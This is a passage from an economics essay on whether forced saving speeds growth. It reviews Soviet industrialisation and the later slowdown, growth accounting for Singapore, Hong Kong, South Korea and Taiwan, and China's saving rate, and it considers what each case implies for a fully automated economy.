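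In both Allen's explanation and the one based on monopoly, Soviet industry grew because it hired more people than profit-seeking employers would have. Allen credits the state for this, while Cheremukhin and colleagues note that breaking up the monopolies could have achieved it without Stalin.

Even with similar output, welfare differed because the Soviet Union put so much more of its output into investment. The 2013 working paper "Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?" estimates that Stalin's policies reduced people's welfare by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, then raised it by 16% after 1941. It estimates that a typical person born in 1928 ended up 1% worse off. These figures leave out the harm done by repression.

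The 2013 paper also compares the Soviet Union with Japan, a market economy that reduced its obstacles between the wars and raised productivity in manufacturing. It finds that the Soviet Union would have produced substantially more with Japan's wedges and productivity. Allen replies in effect that Japan was the most successful developing economy of the century, so nobody should assume that Russia would have matched it.

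The comparison with a continued NEP depends almost entirely on how fast total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown under it. If TFP had grown at the tsarist trend of 0.5% a year, the NEP economy would have produced more than Stalin's at first, but Stalin's would have overtaken it by the end of the 1930s. If TFP had grown at Japan's rate of 2% a year, the NEP economy would have produced far more than Stalin's. People would have been better off under the NEP in either case.

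Extending the tsarist trend is also risky. Russia had grown partly by exporting wheat while world prices rose, and those prices collapsed between the wars. In 2021, Korolev tried to allow for world conditions by predicting Russia's path without the revolution from the later growth of countries whose economies had moved with Russia's before 1917. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that this method generally puts a Russia without the revolution below the actual Soviet level in the 1930s, though the results vary with the specification. They otherwise favour the more critical view in their survey, which was co-written by Guriev, who also co-wrote the papers on wedges.

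Output and consumption may be the wrong measures of whether forced saving achieved what Stalin wanted. In 1931 he told industrial managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced economies and had ten years to catch up or be crushed by them. A Russia on the tsarist trend might have matched Soviet output in 1940, but with more cloth and fewer steelworks, which would have made tanks harder to build. Forced saving probably did increase military strength, which the comparison of total output misses. Collectivisation contributed much less, since in Allen's simulations it adds only slightly to the capital stock.

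## Why Soviet growth slowed while investment kept rising

The Soviet state kept forcing its people to save after the Second World War, and output grew quickly for about two decades. Growth then slowed, although the state was investing more than ever. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen (2001) finds that investment rose from 22% of output in 1950 to 35% in 1989. This is the hardest historical case for the claim that forced saving gives autocracies an advantage, because a rising investment rate did not even keep growth steady.

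The table gives average yearly growth in percent. Allen takes the first three columns from the economist Gur Ofer, and the last column is output growth minus capital growth.

| | Output | Workers | Capital | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | −3.8 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | −2.8 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | −4.2 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −4.2 |
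| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −4.3 |

From 1950 to 1985, the workforce grew by about 60%, the capital stock nearly fifteenfold and output a little over fourfold. Output per unit of capital therefore fell by about 70%.

These are Western estimates. Official Soviet figures show faster growth, and those of the Soviet economist Grigory Khanin show slower growth, but growth declines in all of them. The investment share is more doubtful. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, finds that it stayed at 27–29% from about 1960, which is hard to reconcile with the capital figures. If capital wore out at 3% a year, the state had to invest 11% of the capital stock's value each year in the 1960s, and 9.3% in the early 1980s, to match the reported growth of the stock. Output per unit of capital nearly halved between those periods, so the investment share should have risen by about 60%. Either the share did rise,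 or capital goods became much cheaper, or the stock grew more slowly than the statistics show. Some economists suspect that the statistics understated inflation in machinery prices, though Allen finds that correcting for one estimate of this inflation makes no important difference.

Whichever share is right, forced saving came to produce much less growth. The state invested about 4 roubles for each rouble it added to yearly output around 1950, and at least 14 by the early 1980s. Ofer estimates that the Soviet economy grew from a quarter of the size of the American economy in 1928 to about 60% in 1977, but then stopped catching up.

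### More machines than workers

At first, most specialists blamed falling productivity. They used the Cobb-Douglas function, in which 1% more capital always adds the same percentage to output, so they had to attribute any slowdown that inputs did not explain to technology or efficiency. In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman dropped this assumption and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from Soviet data for the 1950s and 1960s. He got 0.4. If machines replace workers that poorly, each new machine adds less to output as the number of machines per worker rises.

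Let k be capital per worker relative to its starting level, and let ε be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If σ is constant, then

ε = 1/(1 + ((1 − h)/h)·k^((1−σ)/σ)),

where h is the starting value of ε. Weitzman's estimates were h = 0.639 and σ = 0.403. Taking 1950 as the starting point, they give the following results.

| Capital per worker (1950 = 1) | Reached in | ε | Growth from 8% more capital |
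|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950 | 0.64 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1959 | 0.39 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1970 | 0.19 | 1.5% |
| 8 | about 1982 | 0.08 | 0.6% |

The same yearly investment effort adds five percentage points to growth at the beginning and about half a point at the end, even if nobody invests badly and technology doesn't get worse. If technical progress adds a steady 1.1% a year, the formula predicts growth of 6.4% in the 1950s and 2.2% in the early 1980s. Actual growth was 5.7% and 2.0%. Leaving aside technical progress, even unlimited machinery could only have doubled output per worker from its 1950 level. By 1985 the country was within 5% of that ceiling, so even a much higher saving rate would have raised output very little.

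Allen tests the idea over a longer period by putting Weitzman's function and the investment rates from 1928 onwards, excluding the war years, into Solow's growth model. The simulated economy grows fast under Stalin and slows at about the time the actual economy did, and its income per person in 1989 is within 10% of the actual figure. With an elasticity of 1.0, the slowdown disappears.

In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), Easterly and Fischer repeated Weitzman's work with data up to 1987 and again found a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor and steady technical progress. They also found that, after accounting for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. The Soviet Union relied on capital no more than Japan or South Korea did, but its returns to capital fell much faster.

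Factories also showed signs of a labour shortage. Allen cites figures showing that the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 4.9% in 1970 and 12.2% in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported that 10–12% of newly added capital stood idle for lack of workers. These figures probably exaggerate the shortage, because managers kept spare workers in case the state raised their output targets. But they are what Solow's model would predict for a country where production requires capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions.

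### Old factories and Siberian mines

Allen accepts that the Soviet Union ran out of spare farm workers, but he calls the elasticity of 0.4 an illusion. Economists who estimate σ usually assume that firms choose the cheapest mix of machines and workers. If a state instead puts capital into projects that produce little, capital rises while output barely grows, and the statistics look as if machines could not replace workers. Allen thinks Soviet planners began to do this in the 1960s, when they shifted investment towards refitting old factories and developing Siberia.

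Steel shows the cost of refitting old plants. Japan became the world's most efficient producer by building nine new coastal mills, with an average capacity of 9 million tons a year. The Soviet Union built eight new mills in the 1960s and 1970s, averaging 7 million tons, and productivity in the industry rose. But planners also kept putting money into mills from the 1930s and the nineteenth century, many of which were too small to be efficient and on sites too crowded to expand. Gosplan's own studies found that adding capacity at an old works cost 55% more than at a new site. Refitting did not save labour either. Plants in the Russian republic that received money for it in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%.

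The cheap deposits west of Siberia were running out. Between 1977 and 1982, the rock miners had to remove for each ton of usable iron ore rose from 5 tons to 8. Energy's share of industrial investment, not counting pipelines, rose from 28% to 39% in the decade to 1985. Soviet leaders wanted the country to be self-sufficient in nearly everything, whereas Japan bought its minerals wherever they were cheapest.

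The Soviet Union could also have used less energy. In 1980 it burned the equivalent of 0.95 tons of oil per $1,000 of output, compared with 0.74 in Canada, which is just as cold, and 0.50 in the OECD. Planners wanted to conserve energy, but most factories, farms and homes had no meters. Building an industry to make meters would have taken longer than politicians were willing to wait.

### The military and the incentive to innovate

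Ofer estimates that defence spending rose from less than 10% of output in the late 1950s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, about three times the American share. The money was not the main loss, as Allen calculates that moving the whole increase since the late 1960s into investment would have raised the investment rate from 36% to 40% and hardly changed growth.

Civilian industry's loss of researchers to defence may have mattered more. The number of new prototypes that Soviet industry brought into use each year fell from the 1960s to 1985, with most of the decline in civilian industry. The defence ministries took most of the new technical staff over this period. Even the gas industry suffered, though it was one of the leadership's top civilian priorities. One factory never managed to make a reliable 25-megawatt compressor for the pipelines to Europe, and the most successful large Soviet model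 was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

As an upper limit, Allen attributes the whole fall in productivity growth to the arms race, which would account for about half of the slowdown in income per person. Easterly and Fischer find some evidence that defence spending contributed modestly to the slowdown.

Many specialists blame the planning system for the lack of innovation. A factory that switched to a new product lost output during the changeover, so its manager could miss the year's target and lose a bonus. Research institutes worked separately from factories and often designed things that factories couldn't use. Allen objects that these arrangements were decades old by 1970 and so cannot explain why productivity growth stopped around then. He also cites the cement industry, where plants kept experimenting and improving their kilns.

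His point about timing is weaker than it looks. Ofer argues that borrowing Western technology cheaply became harder as the Soviet Union developed. A system that could copy machines well enough could have failed once it had to invent its own, even if its incentives hadn't changed.

### Why the statistics can't settle it

Low substitution and slowing innovation leave almost the same trace in the figures. Let λ be the rate of technical progress and g the growth of capital per worker. Output per worker then grows at λ + εg. If g is steady, this growth rate changes each year by

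λ′ − ((1 − σ)/σ)·ε(1 − ε)·g²,

where λ′ is the yearly change in λ. With σ = 0.4, ε = 0.4 and g = 6%, the second term lowers growth by 0.13 percentage points a year, or 1.3 points a decade. Setting σ to one makes that term zero, but technical progress that slows by 1.3 points a decade would produce the same path. To tell them apart, economists would need periods in which capital per worker grew at very different speeds. In the Soviet Union it grew by about 6% a year in every period after 1960. In a market economy, wages and profits offer a clue to how much labour and capital add to output, but Soviet wages were set by the state.

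Weitzman himself ran into this problem in *Technology Transfer to the USSR* (1979), a study of Soviet industry from 1960 to 1975. He tested a function with a constant elasticity and steady progress against a Cobb-Douglas function in which the rate of progress could change. They fitted about equally well overall, though the Cobb-Douglas function did better in chemicals and machine building. It showed progress speeding up in both of those sectors and in industry as a whole, and slowing only in petroleum, which does not support the idea that innovation was fading. But Weitzman did not believe some of the estimates. His estimate of σ for industry as a whole was 100, with a standard error of 5,770. His main aim was to find out whether imported Western machinery was more productive than Soviet machinery. In one version of the test, the data could not rule out that a Western machine was worthless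 or that it was worth hundreds of Soviet ones.

Beare (2008) pointed out in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* that Easterly and Fischer's finding of steady technical progress rested partly on a mistake. They had allowed the rate of progress to differ by decade, but their method made the level of technology jump whenever the rate changed. For example, a fall in the rate from 1.1% to 0.6% after twenty years would have cut output by 10% overnight. Soviet output never dropped like that, so the method could hardly produce anything except a nearly constant rate.

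*Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth* (Saul, 2017) reports that the correction raises the estimated elasticity of substitution from 0.37 to 0.75. In the corrected results, technical progress falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s, though the margins of error are much wider. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepts Beare's criticism but still finds a low elasticity with a modified model. According to Saul, technical progress also falls strongly in that model.

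The choice of data matters about as much as the choice of model. Saul gets elasticities of around 0.4 with the CIA's figures, but 0.69 after replacing the CIA's output and labour series with those of the Conference Board, a research organisation. Nakamura (2015) finds a very low elasticity, about 0.25, along with slowing productivity growth, and concludes that these results neither support nor reject Weitzman's explanation.

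### Evidence from Japan and from coal

Allen's best-known argument against Weitzman compares the Soviet Union with Japan. In 1950 Japan was the poorer country, with an income per person of $1,873 against $2,834. Both countries then raised their investment rates, reaching 38% in Japan and 35% in the Soviet Union by 1989. By then Japan had almost twice as much capital per person as the Soviet Union, and its income per person was $17,757 against $7,078. If accumulating capital had been enough to stop Soviet growth, it should have stopped Japan's too.

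Allen takes this to mean that Japan's elasticity was much higher, at around one. But later reviews by Knoblach et al. and Gechert et al. put the elasticity in market economies well below one, so 0.4 may not be unusual. Something else would then have to explain the difference, such as technical progress that made each Japanese worker more productive. Allen could be wrong about the elasticity and still be right that a labour shortage alone doesn't explain the Soviet decline.

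Individual industries give a better test. With constant returns to scale, an industry that increases both capital and labour by at least 25% should increase its output by at least 25%, whatever the elasticity, unless its inputs become less productive. Between 1975 and 1985, Soviet coal mining increased its capital by 62% and its workforce by 25%, but its output rose by only 4%. A shortage of workers can't explain that. The industry was moving from the mines of eastern Ukraine to poorer coal in Siberia.

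The oil industry also fails the test, though less clearly. Its capital grew 2.4-fold and its workforce grew by a quarter. Allen writes that oil output fell by 21%, but this seems to be his figure for the fall in productivity. His other numbers imply that output rose by about a fifth.

The figures for steel and other ferrous metals fit both explanations. Capital grew by 55%, employment by 9% and output by 10%, as Weitzman would expect if workers were the bottleneck. The evidence that planners wasted money comes from what the refitted mills cost and whom they hired, not from these figures alone. Electricity and gas did much better over the same period, so planning didn't ruin every industry that received capital.

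Labour shortages and poor planning may also have made each other worse. Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, measures the efficiency of Soviet labour and capital separately. For most of the postwar period, labour became much more efficient and moved closer to the American level. Capital became less efficient, and the decline came from buildings rather than machines. Kukić suggests that planners started more projects than they had workers to complete, which left many buildings unfinished and idle.

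### What was left for consumers

Consumption, including health care and education, fell from 64% of output in 1950 to 55% in 1980, in Ofer's figures. In most countries, the share was at least ten points higher. Because output grew so much, total Soviet consumption still roughly tripled, and by 1970 people ate about as many calories as Western Europeans. But Ofer finds that Soviet citizens were catching up with Western living standards very slowly, if at all.

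When growth slowed, the state cut its plans for consumer goods first. Ofer argues that this slowed growth further, because people had less reason to work hard for wages they could not spend on things they wanted. Forced saving therefore reduced the work effort that investment depended on.

### How much would carry over to an automated economy

Full automation would remove the labour shortage and the problem of motivating workers. Soviet capital grew by 6.3% a year in the early 1980s. If new machines could also have done the work of the missing workers, output could have grown about as fast, instead of at 2.0%, and the state would have had more to reinvest each year. If Weitzman was right, the Soviet slowdown is almost no evidence about whether forced saving would work in an automated economy.

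Robots would not raise the iron content of ore or fix the poor location of a steel mill. In the earlier AK example, a country that saved 40% of its output grew at 7% a year. If it wasted a third of its investment, it would grow at 3%. Investment tied up in unfinished buildings would be an especially large loss in an economy that could otherwise double within a year or two. The arms race might also recur, because a state that forces saving for military reasons would be tempted to assign its best AI researchers, human or artificial, to weapons.

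Growth fell by 3.2 percentage points between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Conventional growth accounting attributes roughly 1.2 points of this to slower growth of labour, capital and land, and the other 2.0 to falling productivity growth. If bad investment, depleted mines and weak innovation caused all of the productivity loss, well over half of the slowdown could recur in an economy without workers. If low substitution between capital and labour caused the slowdown, hardly any of it would recur. The coal and steel evidence makes the second extreme hard to believe, and the idle machines are evidence against the first.

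If Allen is right, the Soviet successes of the 1930s are also a poor guide to an automated economy. He argues that factories mostly carried out the plans of the 1970s, but that the plans made no sense. Building steelworks had been an obvious choice when the country had little industry and millions of spare workers. Ofer adds that the information planners need grows faster than the economy. Robots would give an automated economy spare labour like that of the Soviet Union in 1930, but its planners would have to manage an economy at least as complex as the Soviet one in 1980.

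## Saving and growth in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore

As the Soviet economy slowed, supporters of forced saving turned to East Asia for better examples. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore all grew fast for decades, and their people became rich. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia.

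Comparing these five economies is more useful than studying any one alone, because they had different governments and invested very different shares of output. Japan held competitive elections throughout. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships until the late 1980s. Britain ruled Hong Kong as a colony until 1997, and one party has won every general election in Singapore since 1959.

### How governments raised and steered saving

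Singapore relied most on compulsion. Under its Central Provident Fund, which began in 1955, workers and employers each pay a percentage of the wage into an account in the worker's name. Each side paid 5% at first, 15% by 1975 and 25% by 1984. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Young, 1992) reports that contributions peaked in 1985 at 14.9% of national income, or 36% of national saving. Workers could spend the money on housing or approved shares but could withdraw little of it otherwise, even when they retired. The Fund lent nearly all the money to the government, which also ran large budget surpluses and invested in housing, industrial estates and state-owned companies.

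Compulsory saving also made workers more expensive for investors to hire. In 1986, after a recession, the government cut the employers' contribution rate to 10% to encourage investment.

South Korea directed savings more than it forced people to save. Its military government took over the commercial banks in 1961 and decided who could borrow. In the late 1960s, exporters paid about 6% interest while ordinary loans cost around 25%. Ministries set export targets for industries and firms, and President Park Chung-hee reviewed the results at monthly meetings. Much of the early money came from foreign loans. To attract domestic savings, the government roughly doubled deposit rates in 1965, and households chose to deposit far more. In the 1970s, though, inflation often exceeded deposit rates, so savers subsidised the shipyards and chemical plants that the state favoured. The government also held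 down wages by suppressing independent unions.

Taiwan mostly used incentives to encourage saving and investment. It paid high interest on deposits, exempted some of that interest from tax and gave five-year tax holidays to firms that invested in approved industries. But until the early 1970s it also required rice farmers to get their fertiliser from the state in exchange for rice, at a rate that favoured the state. Preobrazhensky had recommended much the same policy for the Soviet Union.

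In Japan, households put their money in the post office, where interest on small accounts was tax-free until 1988. The finance ministry lent this money to public corporations and development banks. No one was required to open an account, although the state limited deposit rates and mortgages were hard to get, so families had to save for years to buy a home. Hong Kong's government largely left saving and investment alone.

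### Two similar cities

Hong Kong and Singapore are the closest thing to a controlled test of forced saving. Both were British trading ports with little industry before the Second World War, and most people in both came from southern Chinese families. Both later moved from textiles into electronics and then finance. Their incomes per person were close in 1960 and grew by about 6% a year until 1985. But Singapore raised its investment rate from 9% of output in 1960 to 43% in 1984, while Hong Kong's stayed near 20%. Voters could not realistically replace the government in either city, so the comparison does not test the effect of autocracy.

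Young asked why so much extra investment had not put Singapore far ahead. He used growth accounting, which subtracts the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output and attributes the rest to TFP:

TFP growth = output growth − θ × capital growth − (1 − θ) × labour growth,

where θ is capital's share of income. The table gives his simplest version.

| | Hong Kong, 1971–90 | Singapore, 1970–90 |
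|---|---|---|
| Output multiplied by | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Capital multiplied by | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Workers multiplied by | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Capital's share of income | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Part of growth due to TFP | 35% | −8% |

In logarithms, which growth accounting uses, Singapore's output grew by 1.545, its capital by 2.402 and its workforce by 0.825. With a capital share of 0.533, the extra capital and labour should have raised output by 1.665, slightly more than it actually rose, which implies that productivity fell slightly. Young's more detailed estimates, which allow for workers' education and different kinds of capital, give much the same result. Even when he uses Hong Kong's lower capital share, Singapore's productivity growth rises only to zero.

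The return on capital in Singapore fell from about 40% a year around 1970 to between 7% and 13% for most of the 1980s, while Hong Kong's was still above 20% in the mid-1980s. Singapore's own savers probably earned less than the average. American manufacturers there made well over 30%, according to a survey that Young cites, partly because the state offered foreign firms tax holidays and, by many accounts, cheap land and loans. Workers' compulsory savings may therefore have helped pay for foreign investors' profits.

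Young thinks Singapore changed industries too quickly. A factory becomes more productive as its workers learn, but Singapore kept moving into new products before it had mastered the old ones. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, its manufacturing workforce shifted between industries about two and a half times as much as Hong Kong's. If he is right, the state's choice of industries caused part of the problem, and full automation might not prevent it.

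Hong Kong had important advantages over Singapore that weaken the comparison. In 1966 more than half of Singapore's workers had no schooling, compared with about a fifth of Hong Kong's. Refugees from Shanghai had also brought experienced managers, technicians and orders for machinery to Hong Kong. Singapore may have needed to invest more just to keep up, in which case forced saving achieved more than the similar growth rates suggest.

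### Krugman's forecast

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994, published in a journal in 1995) extended Young's accounts to South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea's investment rate rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to nearly 40% by 1991. Taiwan's rose from about 10% to a peak of 27% in 1975. More people also took jobs, and workers were better educated than before. After allowing for these changes, Young found that productivity in the four smaller economies had grown no faster than in many rich or Latin American countries, although their capital and labour had grown unusually fast.

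Paul Krugman made these findings famous in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994), where he wrote that Singapore had mobilised resources on a scale that "would have done Stalin proud". The employed share of its population had risen from 27% to 51% and could not double again. Investment had risen from 11% of output to over 40%, and he thought a rate of 70% would be ridiculous. He expected East Asia to keep growing faster than the West for at least a decade, but more slowly than before.

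Krugman treated Japan differently because both its inputs and its efficiency had grown quickly. Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau attributed 46% of Japan's growth from 1957 to 1990 to technical progress, according to a table in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. Their figure is 35% for Hong Kong, 23% for Singapore and about 15% for South Korea and Taiwan. They rank Singapore above South Korea and Taiwan, while Young ranks it last, which shows how much these estimates depend on method.

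Krugman notes that Japan's growth fell from 8.9% a year between 1963 and 1973 to 3.7% between 1973 and 1992, although it was still investing nearly twice as large a share of output as the United States. Had the earlier trend continued, Japan's economy would have overtaken America's by 1998, but in 1992 it was still only 42% as large.

Krugman's argument depends on machines needing workers. He said Singapore could not repeat its increases in employment, education and the investment rate. Under full automation, the first two increases would no longer matter, and the third would not need repeating, because a constant investment rate of 40% is enough to keep growth steady in an AK economy.

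### Checking the accounts against wages and interest rates

The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh measured productivity in another way. If a country produces more from the same capital and labour, either workers or the owners of capital must be earning more, so TFP growth can also be calculated as

TFP growth = (1 − θ) × wage growth + θ × growth in the return on capital,

with wages and returns both adjusted for inflation. This avoids official estimates of the capital stock, which could be wrong. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia*, found that Singapore's return on capital had stayed constant, although it should have fallen if capital had really piled up as fast as the official figures showed. The table compares the two methods for roughly 1970 to 1990, in percent a year, as Fernald and Neiman (2011) report them.

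| | Output growth | TFP growth, Young's method | TFP growth, Hsieh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Taiwan | 8.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| South Korea | 9.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Singapore | 8.1 | −0.5 | 1.8 |

In Young's column, economies with higher peak investment rates consistently have lower productivity growth. Hsieh's column has no such pattern, so the case that forced saving hurt efficiency depends largely on whether Young's or Hsieh's estimate for Singapore is right.

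For Singapore, Young's figures imply that wages grew by 1.8% a year and the return on capital fell by 3.0% a year. Hsieh estimates that wages grew by 3.1% and the return rose by 0.4%. With labour's share at 0.516, the formula gives −0.5% a year with Young's figures and 1.8% with Hsieh's.

Fernald and Neiman mostly side with Young. They argue that Hsieh's interest rates measure the cost of capital for ordinary firms, but not for the multinationals and state-linked companies that the government favoured. Those companies got tax breaks, cheap land and government loans at about three percentage points below the bank rate. Allowing for falling taxes lowers Hsieh's 0.4% by 0.9 points, and allowing for the shift of capital towards favoured firms lowers it by another 0.5. A decline in monopoly profits relative to capital accounts for 1.4 more points of the gap, leaving 0.6 unexplained, perhaps because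 of unrecorded subsidies.

They do not settle the disagreement about wages. If Hsieh is right about wages and Young about everything else, Singapore's productivity grew by about 0.2% a year, which is still very low for a country growing at 8%.

Fernald and Neiman also divide the economy into industries that the state favoured, such as manufacturing and finance, and those it did not, such as construction and shops. Favoured industries grew by 9.6% a year, but their technology, measured by output per unit of input, got worse by 1.3% a year, while technology in the other industries improved by 1.5% a year. The division is rough because it treats each industry as either wholly favoured or not favoured at all, but the result holds when Fernald and Neiman change their main assumptions.

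A decline like that would greatly slow growth in an automated economy. In the earlier AK example, a country that saved 40% of its output grew at 7% a year. If output per unit of capital fell by 1.3% a year, growth would drop to about 3% after twenty years, even with no shortage of workers.

### Learning to use the machines

The economists Richard Nelson and Howard Pack replied to Young and Krugman in 1999 that growth accounting overstates capital's contribution to growth. They argued that buying machines was the easy part for firms in South Korea and Taiwan, which also had to learn to run unfamiliar equipment, manage larger factories and find foreign customers. Without this learning, they said, the extra machines would have added far less to output.

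Their point depends on the elasticity of substitution, as the argument about the Soviet slowdown did. Suppose capital initially earns half of income and capital per worker rises fivefold. Without any learning, output per worker rises by 124% if the elasticity is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), but by only 67% if it is 0.5. If the true elasticity is that low, much of the increase in output that growth accountants attribute to capital would not have happened without learning.

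Park and Lau (2015) call the idea that imported technology drove East Asian growth the "assimilationist" view, and say that numerous studies have not agreed on it. New technology often comes built into machines, so the effects of investment and learning are hard to separate. *Growth accounting for a follower economy in a world of ideas* estimates Singapore's return on capital at 10.8% in an ordinary Solow model, and at 13% after counting the technology that came with imported machinery and foreign investment.

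Nelson and Pack's argument works better for South Korea and Taiwan than for Singapore, where Young finds almost no improvement in productivity, as do Fernald and Neiman. The argument is also partly about catching up. A country that already uses the best machines in the world has nobody to copy, so extra saving would not bring it better technology in the same way.

### Singapore after the miracle

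Young wrote in 1992 that the days of Singapore's growth through accumulation were "clearly numbered". Marginal Revolution's *What happened to Alywn Young's Hong Kong vs. Singapore contrast* (2012) revisited his comparison of the two economies. Singapore's growth slowed from over 8% a year before 1990 to about 7% in the 1990s and about 5% in the following two decades. Investment fell to roughly a quarter of output. In 2010 the government complained that labour productivity had grown by only about 1% a year over the previous decade.

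But Singapore did not stagnate as the Soviet Union had. By the mid-2020s its output per person was well over 50% higher than Hong Kong's and had passed that of the United States. Solow's model predicts this pattern for a country that invests more. Other things also changed, including Hong Kong's return to China, so saving cannot explain the whole gap.

Singapore's households have gained much less than its output figures suggest. They consume about a third of what the country produces, compared with about two thirds in Hong Kong, so consumption per person is no higher than Hong Kong's. Foreign companies own a large part of Singapore's industry, and the country invests much of its saving abroad. A government that wanted power would still find this useful, because in an emergency it could redirect the extra output and draw on its foreign assets.

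### Whether growth came first

High saving and fast growth went together in East Asia, but people may have saved more because they were already getting richer. In Japan, fast growth began around 1950, and saving rates became exceptionally high only in the 1960s and 1970s. South Korea was also growing rapidly before it saved much.

Growth can raise a country's saving rate without anyone becoming thriftier. Suppose workers save 20% of their income and spend all of those savings in retirement. If each generation earns 100, workers save 20 while retired people spend 20, and the country saves nothing overall. If incomes double between generations, workers save 40 out of 200 while retired people still spend only 20, so the country saves 10% of its workers' income. People may also keep living modestly for a while after they become rich, which would raise saving further.

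Kumar, Mallick and Sen (2026), in *Does productivity growth boost savings*, tested whether productivity growth raises saving or the reverse, using data on 132 countries from 1961 to 2017. They looked for sudden, lasting jumps and found 26 in productivity growth and 40 in saving. A jump in saving counted only if a country's average saving rate rose by more than five percentage points and stayed high for years. They compared countries before and after each jump and, in a second method, also compared them with countries that had no jump.

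Saving rose after productivity growth jumped and was still higher ten years later, but productivity growth showed no lasting rise after saving jumped. In the Philippines, for example, the saving rate rose by more than 20 percentage points between 1996 and 2002 without a sustained gain in productivity. Using separate panel methods, Kumar and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in productivity growth raises the saving rate by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points.

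This is good evidence that growth caused some of East Asia's saving. But half a point is tiny compared with the rise of more than 30 points in Singapore's investment rate, so government policy must still have mattered a lot there.

Kumar and colleagues also test the other direction, whether saving raises productivity growth. The result is less damaging to the claim about forced saving than it seems, because they don't test whether saving raises output. The Solow and AK models both predict that saving won't raise productivity growth. In a fully automated economy, a country could still outgrow its rivals by saving more, even if its productivity never improved.

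### Saving under elections

Japan is the clearest case of a democracy that saved and invested heavily. It invested more than 30% of its output through most of the 1960s and 1970s, while its voters kept re-electing the same party in competitive elections.

Fast growth made this much easier for voters to accept. If an economy grows by 9% a year for ten years while consumption falls from 65% of output to 55%, total consumption still doubles. Japanese voters could have both high investment and a better life, and voters in a fast-growing automated economy might be able to as well.

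South Korea and Taiwan allow a more direct test, because both began to democratise in 1987. South Korea held a free presidential election that December. Taiwan lifted martial law that year but did not elect its president directly until 1996.

South Korean unions then did what Galenson had feared. Strikes rose from 276 in 1986 to 3,749 in 1987, and factory wages roughly doubled over the next four years, rising much faster than prices. But investment also rose, reaching nearly 40% of output by 1991, according to Young's figures. Saving stayed above a third of output, and the economy grew by about 8% a year in the 1990s until the financial crisis of 1997. Investment has since settled at around 30% of output, still high for a rich country.

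In Taiwan, saving fell after 1987, from about 38% of output to below 30% by the mid-1990s, possibly because of the pressure for consumption that critics of democracy had predicted. But Taiwan had been investing only about 20% of its output at home and sending most of its remaining savings abroad, so domestic investment could rise to about a quarter of output even as saving fell. Growth slowed to between 6% and 7% a year, as it usually does when a country gets richer. By the early 2020s Taiwan was saving around 40% of its output, more than it ever had under martial law.

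These results agree with the cross-country evidence that democratisation does not reduce investment, but they come from only two countries, and both kept banks, companies and habits that had developed under dictatorship. They show that a democracy can keep investment high once growth is under way. Japan shows that a democracy can also raise investment from a low level. No government in these three countries asked voters to accept a long fall in living standards.

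### Export discipline

These states could use exports to find out which investments were failing. A ministry that lends to a steelworks may not want to admit that the steel is bad, but a foreign shipbuilder will buy from someone else. South Korean firms needed exports to get cheap credit, and those that kept missing their targets risked losing it. Officials could check export sales in customs records, which were harder to fake than a factory's own reports. Soviet managers had no such customers to satisfy and could often meet their targets with goods that nobody wanted.

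South Korea's steel industry shows what this could achieve. In the late 1960s the World Bank advised against building a large steelworks there. The state built one anyway, on a new coastal site at Pohang, with Japanese money and technology. By the 1980s the plant was among the cheapest producers in the world. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was spending heavily on refitting cramped old mills.

The discipline of exporting had limits, because a foreign buyer sees a product's price but not what the exporter's government spent to lower it. Fernald and Neiman find that Singapore's favoured industries became less efficient, even though they included manufacturing, which sold to the whole world. Subsidised credit can hide such waste for years if the state keeps lending.

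That happened in South Korea as well. By 1980 many of its new heavy machinery plants were running far below capacity, and the government had to reorganise the industry. By 1997 the debts of the thirty largest business groups averaged about five times their shareholders' funds. When foreign banks stopped renewing their loans that year, several groups failed, and Daewoo, one of the largest, collapsed two years later. By the time the banks withdrew, the country had already spent the money on bad investments.

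Export discipline also requires open foreign markets and a state that needs to sell in them. Singapore and South Korea needed to export because their home markets were small and they had to pay for imported fuel. A large country cut off from its rivals' markets would have to find another way to tell good factories from bad ones.

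## China's investment rate and who is paying for AI

China is the largest economy ever to save as much as the East Asian tigers did. *China's High Savings* (Zhang, Brooks and colleagues, 2018) puts its national saving rate at around 35–40% of output from the 1980s, 52% at the peak in 2008 and 46% in 2017. The American rate in 2017 was 18.9%, according to Conversable Economist's *China's High Savings Rate* (2019). Whether this supports premise 1 depends on how much of the saving the government forced.

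### Why households consume so little

Chinese households consumed 38% of output in the late 2010s, compared with a world average of 60%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average Chinese person had about the same income as the average Brazilian but consumed about as much as the average Nigerian.

Household consumption equals income minus saving, so this 22-point gap has two parts. Chinese households saved 15 points more of national output than households elsewhere. The other 7 points must come from households receiving a smaller share of output.

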